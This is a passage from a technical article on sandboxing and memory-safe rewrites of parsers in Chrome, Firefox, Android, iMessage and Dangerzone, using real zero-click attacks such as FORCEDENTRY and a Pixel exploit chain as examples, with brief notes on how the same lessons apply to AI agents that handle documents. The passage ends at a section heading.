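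An image's pixels remain untrustworthy after parsing, as a file path does. An attacker who controls the decoder could replace a site's icon with a bank's logo, and the resulting pixel grid would pass every check. Text that matches an RE2 pattern is not necessarily safe to use either.

Chromium has since replaced its PNG decoder as well. Shnatsel (2026), in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*, reports that a Rust decoder has been the default on all platforms since version 139, released in August 2025. Chromium later removed its graphics library's dependence on libpng, the C library that previously decoded PNGs. A decoder in a safe language complies with the rule even in a privileged process, so the conversion is now an extra protection for PNGs, but it is still necessary for formats that Chrome decodes only in C or C++.

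### Checking fonts and confining font code

A font is harder to reduce to a grid of pixels because the browser has to draw its letters at many sizes and position them according to rules in the file. Browser makers have therefore had to protect the code that parses fonts.

Chrome first passes web fonts (fonts downloaded by a page rather than installed on the computer) through the OpenType Sanitizer. The sanitizer parses the font, checks that its tables are valid, and writes a new file from what it has accepted. This stops many malformed fonts from reaching the main font library. But that library still has to interpret the new file's tables and small programs, so a font that passes the checks can still trigger a bug that the sanitizer's developers did not anticipate.

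Chrome parses web fonts in a sandbox and fuzzes its font libraries. *Memory safety for web fonts* (Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw, 2025) acknowledges that font flaws have repeatedly reached users despite these measures.

In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tried to contain the damage within the renderer by isolating Graphite, a C++ library that Firefox needs for certain complex fonts. Few websites use such fonts, but any website could send one, so a bug in Graphite put every Firefox user at risk. Mozilla considered the library too small to justify its own process and too specialised to be worth rewriting in Rust.

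Mozilla instead used RLBox, a tool from researchers at several American universities that confines a library inside an existing process. When Mozilla builds Firefox, it translates the Graphite font library into WebAssembly, a language designed for running untrusted code in web pages, and then into ordinary machine code. The machine code keeps two of WebAssembly's restrictions. Graphite can read and write only its own region of memory, and it cannot jump to arbitrary code elsewhere in Firefox. An attacker who hijacks Graphite can distort the text on the page but cannot directly read the user's email held in the same process.

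Firefox must also check whatever Graphite returns. Suppose a function in the library should return a number from 0 to 16, which Firefox uses to look up an item in a list. A hijacked library could return 5,000, and Firefox would read memory far outside the list. RLBox therefore marks everything that comes out of the library as "tainted", and Firefox will not compile if a programmer uses a tainted value without checking it.

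Retrofitting these checks by hand had proved very difficult. When Narayan and colleagues isolated Firefox's JPEG decoder and other libraries, they made many mistakes that they discovered only after building RLBox to catch them. In some cases, the browser checked a value in memory it shared with the library, then read it again after the library could have changed it. RLBox helps programmers avoid this mistake but cannot rule it out, and it cannot verify that a programmer's check is the right one.

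To measure the overhead of isolating Graphite, the researchers used a page that redrew its text ten times at different sizes, so that Firefox could not reuse earlier work. Graphite's code took 85% longer to run, and Firefox's font rendering as a whole took 50% longer. Peak memory use rose by 0.68%. They judged that users would not notice, because the network and large images usually delay pages more than fonts do.

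The isolated version of Graphite reached Linux and Mac users in 2020. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced it for every platform Firefox supports and extended the method to four more components, including the decompressor for web fonts. Mozilla also began paying researchers who could break out of the RLBox sandbox, even if they found no flaw in the library inside it.

The method does not suit components that share too much memory with the rest of the browser or that would become too slow. Narayan and colleagues say that confining the JavaScript engine, which runs a page's scripts, would achieve little. An attacker who controls the engine can run any script in the page and so already controls the page. Font and image decoders are better candidates because they need almost no privileges.

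### Replacing FreeType with Skrifa

Google chose to rewrite Chrome's font code. Chrome had long used FreeType, an open-source C library, as its main font engine on Android, ChromeOS and Linux. Röttsches and colleagues praise its quality but note that it dates from a time when malicious fonts were less of a concern. Keeping up with the bugs that fuzzing found in FreeType took at least a quarter of one engineer's time.

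Fuzzing also missed some bugs and found others only after Chrome had shipped the code. The tables in a font depend on one another, so a random change to one usually produces a file that the library rejects before reaching its more complicated code. One serious flaw in the code for colour fonts took more than ten months to find. New features kept adding bugs even when programmers wrote the code defensively.

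In March 2025, days before Google explained its decision, Facebook's security team disclosed a FreeType flaw that attackers may already have used. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-27363* (2025), FreeType could miscalculate how much memory it needed when parsing certain fonts, reserve too little and write past the end of it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-27363* (2025) lists the flaw as actively exploited. The flaw affected only version 2.13.0 and earlier, so the products at risk were those that still included an old copy of the library. Facebook did not disclose whom the attackers had targeted or through which program.

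Google's replacement is Skrifa, a library written in Rust. Rust prevents the kind of error behind both this flaw and the one that attackers exploited in Windows with Duqu. For speed, Skrifa treats raw bytes from the file as structured data without copying them, which is the one operation it needs that Rust cannot check. Its developers left this to bytemuck, a widely used library, so that reviewers can audit the unsafe code in one place.

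The new library's letters also had to look the same as the old one's. The developers wrote a tool called fauntlet that runs batches of fonts through both FreeType and Skrifa in many configurations and compares the results. They then compared the final images pixel by pixel, using different methods of smoothing the letters and fitting them to the screen. About 700 automated tests check individual parts of the library.

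They have also fuzzed Skrifa continuously since June 2024. By March 2025, this had found 39 bugs, none of them critical to security. Some made text look wrong, and others caused controlled crashes before the program could damage memory. This is fairly good evidence that Rust made the font code safer, though the same team argues that fuzzing explores fonts poorly. The stronger reason to expect fewer exploitable bugs is that Rust rules out the most dangerous kinds.

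Google introduced Skrifa gradually. *Upcoming roll-out plans for the Rust-based secure font stack in Blink* (Röttsches, 2024) describes a plan to start with rarely used formats, watch for problems, then move to common ones. In October 2024, Google enabled Skrifa for a much wider range of fonts for half the users of a test version of Chrome. Chrome 133, released in early 2025, used Skrifa for all web fonts on Linux, Android and ChromeOS.

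Later in 2025, Chromium (2025) also made the Rust code the default for fonts installed on Linux and Android devices. That September, the developers went back to FreeType for cataloguing fonts on Linux computers because some broken fonts produced incorrect entries (Chromium, *Disable Fontations FontConfig indexing and disregard old caches*). They have since switched the Rust version back on.

On Windows and macOS the change is much smaller. Chrome normally uses the operating system's own font code there, and Skrifa handled only web fonts that the system could not draw. *Intent to Ship* (Röttsches, March 2026) announced that from version 148 Chrome would use the Rust code on every platform for fonts with avar2, a new feature that gives designers finer control over fonts with adjustable styles. Röttsches noted that this was safer than using the system's code. Ordinary fonts on Windows and macOS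 still depend on Microsoft's and Apple's parsers.

### Memory, speed and refused features

Of these changes, site isolation took the most work. Over five years, about 350 contributors added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Much of the work went into features designed for pages that ran in a single process. To search for a word on a page, for example, Chrome now has to collect results from several renderers without revealing one site's content to another.

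With site isolation, the median Chrome user had 6.2 renderer processes running instead of 4.4. Reis and colleagues found that total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, less than the increase in processes might suggest, because each renderer had less to do. The time before a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25% across the loads they compared. Going back to a previous page slowed more, because the browser often has that page stored and can't use a wait for the network to start a process. For the faster back navigations, the delay rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds. The Chrome team accepted the slowdown and extra memory use because it considered other defenses against Spectre inadequate.

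Using more processes would make Chrome more secure, but Chromium's security team has concluded that this approach is reaching its limits. For instance, giving each site its own network process would make a flaw in the network code much less serious, but would greatly increase the number of processes. The main difficulty is on phones, because when Chrome uses more processes on Android, the system closes other apps and background tabs far more often.

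Confining a library within the renderer's process can be faster than moving it to a separate one. In a test on 11 websites, Narayan and colleagues isolated six of Firefox's decoding and decompression libraries with an early version of RLBox. Pages loaded 3% more slowly when the libraries stayed in the renderer's process and 13% more slowly when they ran in separate processes. Peak memory rose by 25% with the libraries in the renderer's process and by 18% with separate processes, but only while pages were loading. A separate sandbox for each image would have added too much overhead, so images of the same type from the same origin shared one, and a malicious image could interfere with the others in its sandbox.

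Rewriting a decoder in Rust avoids the overhead of another process, but someone has to write the new decoder and make it match the old one. Saving a quarter of an engineer's time would hardly justify a new font engine by itself. Google's case also depends on avoiding flaws that fuzzing would have missed and on faster work afterwards, since developers can add features with less fear of creating a vulnerability. Röttsches said in 2024 that another goal was to move some font work out of the sandbox, which the Rule of 2 allows once the code is in a safe language.

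Chromium's security team acknowledged that the rule has also sometimes kept developers from shipping a feature, because the feature would have had to parse untrusted data in a new process and starting one would have used too many resources. The team concluded that preventing memory-safety bugs at their source now took fewer resources than continuing to contain them.

JPEG XL is a recent example of how this affects which image formats a browser supports. Chromium had dropped an earlier experiment with the format, which used a C++ decoder. When the team reversed its position, it asked for a memory-safe decoder, according to DevClass' *Google's Chromium team decides it will add JPEG XL support*. In November 2025, *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs* (Januschka, 2025) proposed a decoder written entirely in Rust for the format, which makes files 30 to 50% smaller than JPEG does. The Rule of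 2 would have allowed the C++ decoder inside a sandboxed renderer, so the team asked for more than its own rule requires.

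## Media decoding on Android and in Apple's iMessage

A phone may decode a picture or voice recording as soon as a message arrives, so that it can show a preview or transcript, whereas a browser decodes a page's images after the user has chosen to visit the page. Anyone who knows the phone owner's number can therefore send a file straight to the phone's decoders, however careful the owner is about links and attachments. Researchers call attacks of this kind "zero-click".

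Groß (2020), a researcher at Project Zero, described an attack on iMessage, the messaging service on iPhones. An attacker who had only the owner's phone number or email address could take control of an iPhone within a few minutes if it lacked an update from August 2019. Google had already moved most of Android's media decoders into tighter sandboxes by then, and Apple did the same for most of iMessage's parsing in 2020.

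### Stagefright and Android's media processes

In 2015 the security researcher Joshua Drake disclosed several flaws in libstagefright, the Android library that parsed audio and video files. A video in a multimedia message could trigger some of them before the recipient opened the message.

Most of the flaws were integer overflows, according to Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016). A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space wraps round to a small one, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. The library used such results to decide how much memory to reserve, so a malicious file could make it reserve too small a buffer and then overflow it.

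The flaws were especially serious because the library ran in mediaserver, a process that handled most of Android's media tasks. Its sandbox had to allow everything those tasks required, including access to the camera, the microphone, Bluetooth and the internet. An attacker who hijacked the video parser could use all of these, although the parser needed almost none of them. SecurityWeek reports that after Stagefright, Google patched critical flaws in mediaserver almost every month.

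Google changed both the media code and its privileges in Android 7.0, released in 2016. It compiled the code with automatic checks that stop the program when a calculation overflows, so an attacker who triggers an overflow can cause a crash but not corrupt memory. The checks also catch overflows that a faulty patch misses. The first patch for one libstagefright flaw tested for an overflow but mixed numbers of different sizes, so it could miss some cases that the automatic check would have caught. Many overflows in the existing code were harmless, and Google's media team had to find and fix most of them so that the checks would not needlessly crash phones.

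Google also split mediaserver into several processes. The table lists them as Google and the Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening* describe them.

| Android version | Process | Job | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 and earlier | mediaserver | Most media tasks | Camera, microphone, graphics, phone functions, Bluetooth, internet, files |
| 7.0 | mediaextractor | Parsing media files | The fewest permissions of all; cannot open files itself |
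| 7.0 | mediacodec | Decoding audio and video | Very few permissions; no camera, microphone, photos, phone functions, Bluetooth or internet |
| 7.0 | cameraserver | Controlling the camera | Camera |
| 7.0 | audioserver | Sound input and output | Audio devices, Bluetooth |
| 7.0 | mediadrmserver | Decrypting copy-protected media | Certificates and keys |
| 7.0 | mediaserver | Coordinating playback and recording | Files that apps pass to it, plus permissions for the decoders that remain in it |

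To play a video in Android 7.0, an app gives mediaserver access to the file. The extractor process parses the file but cannot open files itself, so it requests the data from mediaserver. It returns the compressed audio and video, which mediaserver passes to the codec process for decoding. An attacker who hijacks the extractor or a decoder can still distort the video, but needs another flaw to use the camera or send anything over the internet. Android also restricts which devices and system calls these processes can use, which leaves fewer ways to attack the kernel.

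The split was incomplete. Decoders for copy-protected video and hardware encoders stayed in mediaserver because chip makers had written code that assumed everything ran in one process. Google's case for the redesign rests on comparing what a libstagefright flaw would expose before and after the change. This comparison is a sound argument about privileges, but it was not a test of whether an attacker could escape the new sandboxes.

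### BlastDoor

Apple introduced BlastDoor, a sandboxed message parser, with iOS 14 in 2020. Groß (2021) spent about a week reverse-engineering it and found that it did "almost all parsing of untrusted data" in iMessage.

Before iOS 14, a process called imagent parsed each incoming message. Imagent now forwards the message to BlastDoor almost immediately. BlastDoor decompresses it, extracts fields such as the text and participant list, checks that each field has the expected type, and interprets any formatting. It then returns a structured record, so imagent no longer has to parse the original message.

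When a message contains a link, the sender's phone packs the web page's title and a preview picture into an archive, which the recipient's phone has to unpack to show a useful notification. A separate process downloads the archive, and BlastDoor unpacks it. Because Apple divided the work among at least seven processes, it could give each one narrow permissions. For example, only two of them need network access.

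Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a mostly memory-safe language, but BlastDoor still calls older C and Objective-C parsers for some formats. According to a comment in the sandbox's rules, the aim is to make BlastDoor "as close to compute-only as possible". It can contact only a handful of other services on the phone and can access almost no files. It cannot open network connections or use the drivers that operate hardware such as the graphics chip. When Groß examined it, Apple had written a filter for system calls but was not yet enforcing it.

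Apple also limited how quickly an attacker can retry. Many attacks depend on guessing where something is in memory, and a wrong guess crashes the process. With each crash, the phone now doubles the delay before it restarts BlastDoor, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would take several hours to half a day instead of a few minutes.

In December 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported a zero-click iMessage attack on journalists and said it did not believe the attack worked on iOS 14. The next year it captured another zero-click iMessage attack that did work on iOS 14.

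That attack and later ones suggest three things to check in any isolated parser: whether all parsing happens inside the sandbox, whether the parser accepts only the formats it needs, and what an attacker who controls the sandboxed process can still reach.

### Parsing outside the sandbox

Citizen Lab found the 2021 attack, FORCEDENTRY, on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to NSO Group, which sells phone spyware to governments. Beer and Groß (2021) analysed a sample and found that it had avoided BlastDoor through a minor feature of iMessage.

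Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop forever instead of playing once. So before showing a message, iMessage passed any attachment whose name ended in ".gif" to a function that changed the number of loops. The function decoded the image and wrote a new one, although its name suggested that it only copied the file. It ran in the IMTranscoderAgent process, outside BlastDoor, and NSO's malicious file hijacked the decoder there.

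Apple fixed the decoder's flaw with iOS 14.8, released on September 13, 2021. A week later, iOS 15.0 moved GIF decoding entirely inside BlastDoor. In October, iOS 14.8.1 restricted the formats that IMTranscoderAgent would accept on phones still running iOS 14.

The attackers did not have to break BlastDoor's sandbox. Like Uniscribe in Windows, the GIF step was easy to overlook, in this case because it seemed only to copy a file. AI agent systems have similar steps, such as making a thumbnail of a document or indexing it for search.

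A second NSO attack, BLASTPASS, shows how hard it can be to tell where decoding happens. It sent malicious images inside passes for Apple's Wallet app, and Apple fixed the two flaws it exploited in September 2023. The security researcher Ben Hawkes suggested that the pass made the phone decode the images outside BlastDoor. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, checked this against samples and crash logs from real attacks and found that the phone had decoded them inside BlastDoor.

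In late 2024, however, Beer received more crash logs, two of which strongly indicated that the Messages app's process could also decode the images outside BlastDoor, through code that previews the pass. Someone had targeted those phones in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix. Sandboxing the decoding may not have protected the other victims either, since Citizen Lab reported that the complete attack could compromise an up-to-date iPhone without any action from its owner.

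Other apps also decode images that strangers send. On August 20, 2025, Apple announced a fix for CVE-2025-43300, a flaw in ImageIO, its general library for decoding images (*About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2*, 2025). A malicious image could make the library write outside its allocated memory, and attackers may already have used the flaw against specific people.

WhatsApp (2025) then disclosed a flaw in its checks on messages that synchronise a user's linked devices. The flaw could make a target's device process content from any web address, and WhatsApp judged that attackers may have combined it with the earlier flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *WhatsApp Patches Zero-Day, Zero-Click Flaw* describes the combination as a zero-click attack.

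Neither company's advisory identifies the process that decoded the image, so it is unclear whether a sandbox contained the attack at any stage. BlastDoor would not necessarily have helped, because it handles iMessages, while ImageIO is a library that runs inside whichever process calls it.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-65346*, published in August 2026, describes a newer ImageIO flaw that could let a malicious image run code on iOS versions before 26.6.1. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* attributes it to an integer overflow, the same kind of mistake as in libstagefright, and credits a researcher on Meta's Red Team X with finding it. Apple did not report that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Patches Critical iPhone Flaws*, so it does not yet provide a test of isolation.

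### Formats the feature did not need

The GIF step in iMessage only needed to decode GIFs, but it used ImageIO, which ignores a file's name and identifies the format from its contents. An attacker could therefore give another type of file a GIF's name and have the phone decode it. Beer and Groß counted more than 20 formats that strangers could reach this way, some of them obscure, and estimated that the decoders probably contained hundreds of thousands of lines of code. FORCEDENTRY used a PDF. If the step had rejected everything except real GIFs, the flaw in the PDF code would have been unreachable, even though the step ran outside BlastDoor.

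BlastDoor was too permissive with Wallet passes. Images in a pass should presumably be PNGs, but the BLASTPASS files contained WebP and TIFF images with names ending in ".png". The passes also lacked several required files. Apple's ordinary software for displaying passes rejected them as malformed, but the version in BlastDoor, which was meant to be secure, tried to display them anyway. Beer guesses that one of Apple's two fixes in 2023 addressed this.

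iMessage also accepts WebP images directly, so stricter checks would not have removed its WebP decoder. But the attack needed both the WebP image and the TIFF file, and the pass delivered them.

The number of formats matters more when a new feature starts decoding files automatically. Google Project Zero (2026) described how AI features led to this on Android phones. Google Messages now transcribes incoming audio before the recipient opens the message, which requires the phone to decode it. On Google's Pixel 9, a second process also decodes the audio, apparently to make messages searchable. An AI agent that summarises its user's inbox exposes its decoders in much the same way, because it may open every attachment without being asked.

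Both processes on the Pixel could use every audio decoder on the phone. One was the Dolby Unified Decoder, which handles formats used mostly in films and television programmes. Android phones do not include software for recording in these formats, so a genuine voice message is very unlikely to use them. Yet the researchers used an audio attachment to exploit a flaw in this decoder and take over the decoding process.

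Google Project Zero (2026) recommended removing the Dolby decoder and other rarely used decoders from automatic processing. Users would still get transcripts of ordinary voice messages, and their phones could still play Dolby audio when they chose to open it. The team found the flaw in less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation. As far as the team knew, Google's fuzzing of the Pixel's media code had never covered this decoder.

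The equivalent for an AI agent is to choose which formats it can decode for each task. An agent that pays invoices may need PDFs and a few image formats, but it has little reason to decode film soundtracks.

### What a hijacked decoder can still reach

IMTranscoderAgent, the process that handled GIFs, ran in a looser sandbox than BlastDoor's. Beer and Groß (2022) worked out how FORCEDENTRY escaped it. The process could send messages to CommCenter, which manages the phone's cellular functions. One kind of message had a field that accepted almost any type of object, which CommCenter then reconstructed. The attackers sent an object containing instructions and used a flaw in the reconstruction to make CommCenter run them.

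The escape involved no memory corruption, so rewriting CommCenter in Rust would not have prevented it. It was possible because the messages could express so much. OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a short list of narrow requests, while Apple's message system was designed to carry complicated objects between processes. Beer and Groß thought the most striking lesson was "the depth of the attack surface reachable" from a sandbox that should have been fairly restrictive. In iOS 15.1, Apple limited what such embedded instructions can do and blocked the route NSO had used. Beer and Groß thought that reconstructing objects from less trusted processes still gave attackers an enormous number of openings.

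On the Pixel 9, Google Project Zero (2026) escaped mediacodec, the sandbox that Google created for decoders after Stagefright, through a hardware driver called BigWave. The driver operates the part of the chip that speeds up decoding of AV1, a video format. It runs in the kernel, and processes in the sandbox could use it. A flaw in the driver allowed the researchers to take over the kernel from inside the sandbox.

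To demonstrate the result, the researchers made the phone take a picture and send it to another computer. Android 7.0 was designed to keep hijacked decoders from using the camera or the network, but its restrictions could not stop an attacker who controlled the kernel.

The Dolby decoder handles sound and has no obvious use for video hardware. It ran in a separate process from the phone's other decoders but under the same sandbox rules, so it could access the video hardware's driver. Separate rules for each decoder might have blocked that access. BlastDoor's stricter rules forbid any interaction with hardware drivers.

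The Pixel 9 also lacked a defence it was meant to have. Android's standard code includes a filter that blocks decoders from making system calls they do not need. A Samsung phone the team tested enforced this filter, but the Pixel 9 did not. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month of one person's work to the attack. It would not have stopped the attack, because decoding legitimately needs every system call required to exploit the driver. The team advises phone makers to check before each release, if possible, that such defences are switched on.

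The Pixel 10 does not have BigWave, so the researchers had to find another way out of the sandbox. Google Project Zero (2026) reported in May that the decoders on this phone could reach a driver that the same developers maintained for a different video chip. Two researchers found a serious flaw in it after two hours and needed less than a day to write a full exploit. Silvanovich and Jenkins presented the attacks on both phones in a conference talk, *A 0-Click Exploit Chain For The Pixel 10*. Both attacks began with the same flaw in the Dolby decoder, and isolation failed both times because code in the sandbox could reach a badly written driver.

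These were demonstrations by researchers, but attackers use the same kind of weakness. Since 2023, Google's threat analysts have reported 16 flaws in Android drivers that attackers were exploiting. Project Zero therefore recommends giving sandboxed processes access to fewer drivers, reviewing new drivers consistently and rewriting the most vulnerable ones in languages such as Rust.

Anyone who runs an AI agent's document decoder needs to make a similar inventory. It would include the obvious routes out, such as the network and shared folders, but also any hardware accelerators the decoder uses and any other process that accepts its messages.

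### Fixing flaws behind a sandbox

Both flaws in the Pixel 9 attack went unpatched for more than six months after Project Zero reported them in June 2025. Android rated the Dolby flaw as moderately severe because a hijacked decoder would be in a sandbox, while Samsung rated it as critical. Android initially gave the BigWave flaw the same moderate rating, apparently because an attacker would first need to control a process that could reach the driver. Each of Android's ratings was reasonable if the other layer was secure, but together the two flaws gave an attacker control of the whole phone.

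Dolby's advisory suggested that its flaw became dangerous when an attacker combined it with others. Project Zero called this inaccurate because the flaw alone was enough to run code in the decoder's process. Almost all modern attacks need a second flaw to escape a sandbox, and Project Zero had told Dolby there was strong evidence that exploit sellers already had such flaws for most Android devices.

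Samsung released the first fix for an Android phone after 139 days, and Google took another 54 days to fix the Pixel. The flaw had been public for 82 days by the time the Pixel was fixed. Part of the delay came from the supply chain. Google told the researchers it did not receive Dolby's repaired code until October 8, about three weeks after the first fixes reached ChromeOS. Google can update some of Android's own libraries directly through its app store, but the Dolby decoder is not part of Android, so its fix had to wait for each phone maker's system update.

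Preventing the memory error would have made the sandbox less important. iPhones and Macs also include the Dolby decoder, but the versions Project Zero tested had automatic checks that stop the program from writing outside the space reserved for its data. The team has not managed to exploit the flaw on those devices. The error was an integer overflow, the kind that Google's checks in Android 7.0 were meant to catch. However, most phone makers receive the decoder from Dolby as a finished binary, and Google's checks evidently did not protect it. Checks like Apple's slow a decoder somewhat, so the team suggests that companies that cannot accept the slowdown in their products should at least use them in testing.

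Android has since changed its rating system and will treat future flaws like the one in the Dolby decoder as critical. It rated the Pixel 10 driver flaw as high severity from the start and fixed it in 71 days. Some vendors give priority to flaws in the decoders, which receive files from strangers, and others to flaws in the sandbox around them. According to Project Zero, either policy can work, but a vendor has to treat at least one flaw in the chain as urgent.

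## Dangerzone: turning documents into plain pixels

Journalists can't follow the usual advice not to open attachments from strangers, because sources send them documents. Dangerzone is a free program that lets them open such files more safely. It opens the document in a sandbox, takes a picture of each page and builds a new PDF from the pictures. Chrome converts PNGs to pixels for the same reason, but Dangerzone handles more than 20 file types, including PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets. The journalist and security engineer Micah Lee created Dangerzone, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation has led its development since 2022.

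### The Qubes "trusted PDF"

The idea came from Qubes OS, an operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and code running in it normally cannot affect anything outside it. Joanna Rutkowska, who led the Qubes project, described a converter for "trusted PDFs" on the blog The Invisible Things (2013).

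Earlier tools cleaned a PDF by removing the parts that looked dangerous, or by rebuilding it from the parts that looked safe. Rutkowska objected that both methods have to parse the original file, which is when most attacks succeed. Qubes could run the parser in a disposable virtual machine, but the user still needs the document back, and a hijacked parser could return another malicious PDF.

Rutkowska's solution was to accept only a "Simple Representation" from the disposable machine. Chromium's programmers would call this a canonical intermediate form. For each page, the machine returns the width, the height, and the amount of red, green and blue in every pixel. The receiver treats whatever arrives as colours, so if a hijacked parser sends something else, the user sees a page of static.

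The conversion does not help much without the isolation. In *How Qubes makes handling PDFs way safer*, Lee compares the Qubes converter with PDF Redact Tools, which simply ran the image program ImageMagick on the original file. A PDF built to attack ImageMagick could still take over the computer.

The Qubes converter also used ImageMagick, but on the receiving side, to turn the pixels back into a PDF. By default, ImageMagick guesses a file's format from its contents. A hijacked parser could have sent a JPEG or a PDF instead of pixels, and ImageMagick would have parsed it outside the disposable machine. Rutkowska prevented this by telling ImageMagick to expect raw pixels. Apple's GIF step in iMessage had no such restriction, which is how a PDF reached the PDF decoder in 2021.

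One reader of the blog suggested cleaning PDFs on a central server instead. Rutkowska replied that anyone who hijacked the server could steal every document sent to it afterward and send malicious files to all its users. Qubes, by contrast, starts a new virtual machine for each conversion. A company whose AI agents send all their attachments to one long-running converter would have the same weakness as the central server.

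### One page in numbers

Dangerzone brings this method to Windows, macOS and other versions of Linux. When the user selects a file, Dangerzone passes it to a sandbox with no network access. There, the office suite LibreOffice converts it to a PDF if it isn't one already, and the PyMuPDF library draws each page as pixels. The sandbox sends out the number of pages, followed by each page's width, height and pixels. Code outside the sandbox turns the pixels into images and combines them into a new PDF. If the user wants searchable text, a text-recognition program adds the words it detects in the images to the PDF.

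Without network access, a hijacked sandbox cannot send the document to anyone. The restriction also stops tracking that doesn't exploit a software bug. Reporters Without Borders' *Securely opening suspicious documents with Dangerzone* gives the example of a PDF that loads an image from a remote server, revealing the journalist's IP address.

An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 pixels high, or 2,174,960 pixels in all. Each pixel takes three bytes, one for each colour:

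1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes

The receiver does this multiplication and checks that it has exactly that many bytes. It should also reject dimensions large enough to use up the computer's memory. It doesn't need to check the pixels themselves, because every possible byte value, from 0 to 255, is a valid amount of colour. Any 6,524,880 bytes therefore make a valid page, even if an attacker chose all of them.

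A parser that opens the original PDF has far more to check. A PDF consists of numbered objects, and the file lists where each one starts. The parser must confirm that these positions lie inside the file, that references between objects do not cause an endless loop, and that decompressed data fits in the memory reserved for it. It then passes any embedded fonts and images to other decoders, which have their own offsets and lengths to check.

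Dangerzone still does all this work, but a mistake in it lets an attacker control only the sandbox. As with Chrome's icons, the attacker could still return a false picture, such as an invoice with a different account number.

### The audit and Dangerzone's own flaws

The security company Include Security spent 12 days testing Dangerzone in December 2023. Its report, *Security Assessment of Dangerzone's Web and Client Applications* (2024), lists three low-risk findings and seven informational ones. The low-risk findings were unsuitable permission settings in the Mac version, risky LibreOffice features that Dangerzone could have switched off, and outdated encryption on the project's website.

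The auditors also gave themselves access inside the sandbox, as if they had already hijacked it, and tried to break out. They failed on every platform. The sandbox is the most important part of the design because Dangerzone's developers assume that attackers will eventually take over the software that opens the documents.

A scan of that software found 79 matches in a vulnerability database, including a critical flaw in Ghostscript, a document-processing library. The auditors rated the outdated software as informational because it was isolated in the sandbox. Freedom of the Press Foundation still released a fix for Ghostscript during the audit. According to its *Dangerzone receives favorable audit*, the foundation's policy is to release a new version whenever a known flaw critically affects the sandbox. Android, by contrast, at first gave the Dolby flaw a lower priority because the decoder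 ran in a sandbox.

Include Security's one concern about the other side of the conversion was that a picture might exploit the text-recognition program, and the new PDF could then be malicious. The auditors thought this unlikely and did not have time to try it.

At the time, Dangerzone built the new PDF in a second container. Since version 0.8.0, released in November 2024, it has built the PDF directly on the user's computer, which avoids several problems with temporary files and disk space. The Freedom of the Press Foundation considers this no less safe, because the boundary between the sandbox and the computer is still in place. That is a good argument for the code that checks and stores the pixels, but text recognition is more complicated because its behaviour depends on the pixels' colours, which an attacker may have chosen. The auditors' concern therefore matters more now than it did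 for the version they tested.

Besides pixels, Dangerzone's sandbox returns text messages about its progress. A flaw in Dangerzone's own code, published in 2023, involved how the command-line version handled these messages. It printed them in the user's terminal without removing control characters, which a terminal interprets as commands. According to Intruder's *CVE-2023-39342*, a hijacked sandbox could use these characters to fake messages or change the window's title. The flaw scored only 3.6 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.4.2 fixed it.

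Such text can do more damage in other terminals. In April 2026 a security team disclosed that iTerm2, a terminal program for Macs, could perform actions in response to untrusted output. By then Dangerzone was already replacing the control characters with a harmless symbol. AI agents have a similar channel if their document converter returns error messages. A hijacked converter could write anything in those messages, and a model might give them more weight than the document because they appear to come from the agent's own system.

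### Strengthening the sandbox

Dangerzone's developers tried virtual machines, as Qubes does, but found them hard to maintain on several operating systems. They settled on Linux containers, which isolate a group of processes from the rest of the system but share its kernel. An attacker who hijacked LibreOffice could therefore try to escape through a flaw in the Linux kernel, much as Project Zero escaped from the Pixel's sandbox through a driver.

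*Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains how version 0.7.0 reduced this risk with gVisor, an open-source program that Google wrote in Go, a memory-safe language. gVisor intercepts LibreOffice's system calls and does most of the processing itself, so LibreOffice never contacts the Linux kernel directly. A strict filter also prevents gVisor from opening files, connecting to the network or starting other programs. If gVisor needs a file, it has to send a request to a separate process, which checks the request first.

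gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, but Dangerzone makes relatively few. gVisor also makes the design more complicated. It runs only on Linux, so on Windows and macOS the document is inside a gVisor sandbox, inside a container, inside a virtual machine.

In April 2026, the developers tested the new layer against copy.fail, a kernel flaw that let any user of a Linux system released since 2017 take full control of it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) reports that the exploit failed inside Dangerzone's sandbox because gVisor does not include the kernel feature that contained the flaw. The test covered only one flaw, but running an attack gives more direct evidence than comparing privileges.

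The developers have also had to keep the older defences working. After an update to Docker Desktop, which then ran the containers on Windows and macOS, Dangerzone no longer applied its own system-call filter consistently. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.9.1 released* (2025) announced the fix. The Pixel 9 lacked a similar filter. In both cases the design was sound, but the product did not fully implement it.

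The sandbox also contained software it didn't need. Dangerzone's container used Alpine Linux, whose LibreOffice package also installed a collection of audio and video decoders. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.8.1 is out* (2024) warned that an office document with embedded audio could exploit flaws in these decoders and run code in the sandbox. Few people who convert a document to pictures need its sound, which makes this case similar to that of the Pixel's Dolby decoder. In 2025 the developers switched to Debian, another version of Linux, which let them install LibreOffice without most of these extras.

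They also made the sandbox easier to update. An emergency fix used to require a full release, tested on every operating system. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.10.0 released* (2025) announced optional automatic updates for the sandbox alone.

That December the foundation offered $300 to the first person to read a secret file inside the gVisor sandbox, $1,000 for one in the container around it, and $1,700 for one on the computer itself. The developers expected someone to read the first file eventually. They acknowledged that nobody would use up a valuable gVisor or kernel exploit for so little money, and said they were mainly looking for simple mistakes in their own code. Even if nobody had claimed the larger rewards, that would be weak evidence that Dangerzone could withstand well-funded attackers.

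### What the new PDF loses

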